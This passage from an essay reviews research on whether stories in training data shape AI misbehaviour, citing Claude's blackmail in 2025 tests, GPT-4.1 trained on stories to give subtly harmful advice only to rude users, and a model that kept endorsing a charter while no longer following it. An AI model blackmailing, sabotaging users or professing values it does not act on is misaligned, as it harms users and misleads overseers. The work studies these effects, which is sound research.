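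Post-training may also introduce faults. In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through post-training and found that its values shifted in ways its developers may not have intended. For example, it became less safe after a stage that trains a model to prefer better answers to worse ones. Kutasov and colleagues rejected this kind of explanation for Claude's blackmail, partly because further training on harmlessness improved the model's behaviour. Other models in the 2025 tests were trained differently, so their blackmail may have had different causes.

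A direct test would compare two models trained on the same text, except that one model's training data would leave out fiction about AI but keep research papers and news about it. No published study seems to have done this yet. Tice and colleagues put the cost of each of their models at about $35,000, so the test would be affordable at that scale.

### Experiments with stories alone

Some studies come closer to answering this question. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) isolated the effect of novels on BERT, a language model from 2018, and found that fiction significantly affected how the model produced characters. It did not examine fictional AIs or misalignment.

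*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments that used only stories, though all the characters were human. In one, the researchers further trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person seeking advice becomes insulting, and the helper responds with friendly but subtly harmful advice.

The researchers then had another AI model talk to GPT-4.1 as a user with everyday problems. When this user turned rude, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations, compared with 0.9% after training on harmless stories only. A hundred stories about people had taught the model to sabotage users who insulted it. It never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite, so testing it only with polite users would not have revealed the problem.

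Another model, Kimi-K2.6, learned preferences that no character had stated. In some stories, the helper gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hinted at dislike by describing fingers that paused over the keys. After training on these stories, the model chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 16% of the time, compared with 43% when the narration was neutral and 66% when it hinted at pleasure.

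Some characters had more influence than others. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which helpful characters started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. They also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. In ordinary chat, the model copied the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. In a similar experiment with GPT-4.1, characters with a Yale mug or a Harvard diploma had more influence than characters from less famous universities.

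If the same is true of fictional computers, HAL would be a worse influence than the Terminator because HAL is much more like a chatbot. It is polite, knowledgeable and helpful until the crew turn against it. But this is a guess, since none of the stories had an AI in them. The results also suggest that removing fictional AIs from the training text might not be enough, because literature has many trusted human advisers who turn out to be traitors.

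These stories were also not much like real fiction. They were short, had almost no plot, repeated one habit many times, and came at the very end of training. A novel about a rogue computer is a tiny part of pretraining, and much more training follows it. *Story Imprinting* therefore shows that stories can change an assistant, but not that existing fiction has done so.

### Better stories for machines

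Several writers accept that stories about AI make AI systems less reliable, and propose training the systems on different stories. Ed Finn had earlier looked to science fiction for help with AI policy. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026), he writes that people have told AI models thousands of frightening stories about AI, as if parents told their toddlers about little except humanity's worst decisions. He thinks models need stories about robots behaving well, because a list of values doesn't show how to apply them.

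Finn calls it "predictable" that Claude acts like the AIs in those stories, which is more certain than the evidence allows. The evidence for his remedy is stronger than the evidence for his diagnosis, but it is mixed. Tice and colleagues tried two sets of hopeful fiction. One consisted of classics rewritten to include a kind AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. Neither set worked nearly as well as their documents about specific dilemmas. Tice and colleagues suggest that most of the text in a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, and that small models may not be able to apply a lesson from a story like *Huckleberry Finn* to a question about deceiving their developers.

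One practical difficulty, according to The Next Web, is that people publish new stories about evil AI faster than Anthropic can write good ones. But volume may matter less than timing, since Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from aligned examples by adding them near the end of training.

Later training can also undo the benefit. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for trading ships, which required dispatchers to follow fair rules instead of chasing profit. They then gave it 8,192 examples of dispatching decisions in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

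The researchers repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still recited the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a user who asked about its values would have been falsely reassured.

If a few examples late in training can override so many documents about a good dispatcher, they might also override many stories about rogue computers, provided the examples cover the right situation. To test what happens when they don't, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the final examples. A model that had never seen the charter made choices that fit those two rules 19% of the time, compared with 53% for a model trained on the charter. That is an improvement, but a shipowner still couldn't rely on the model to follow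 those rules.
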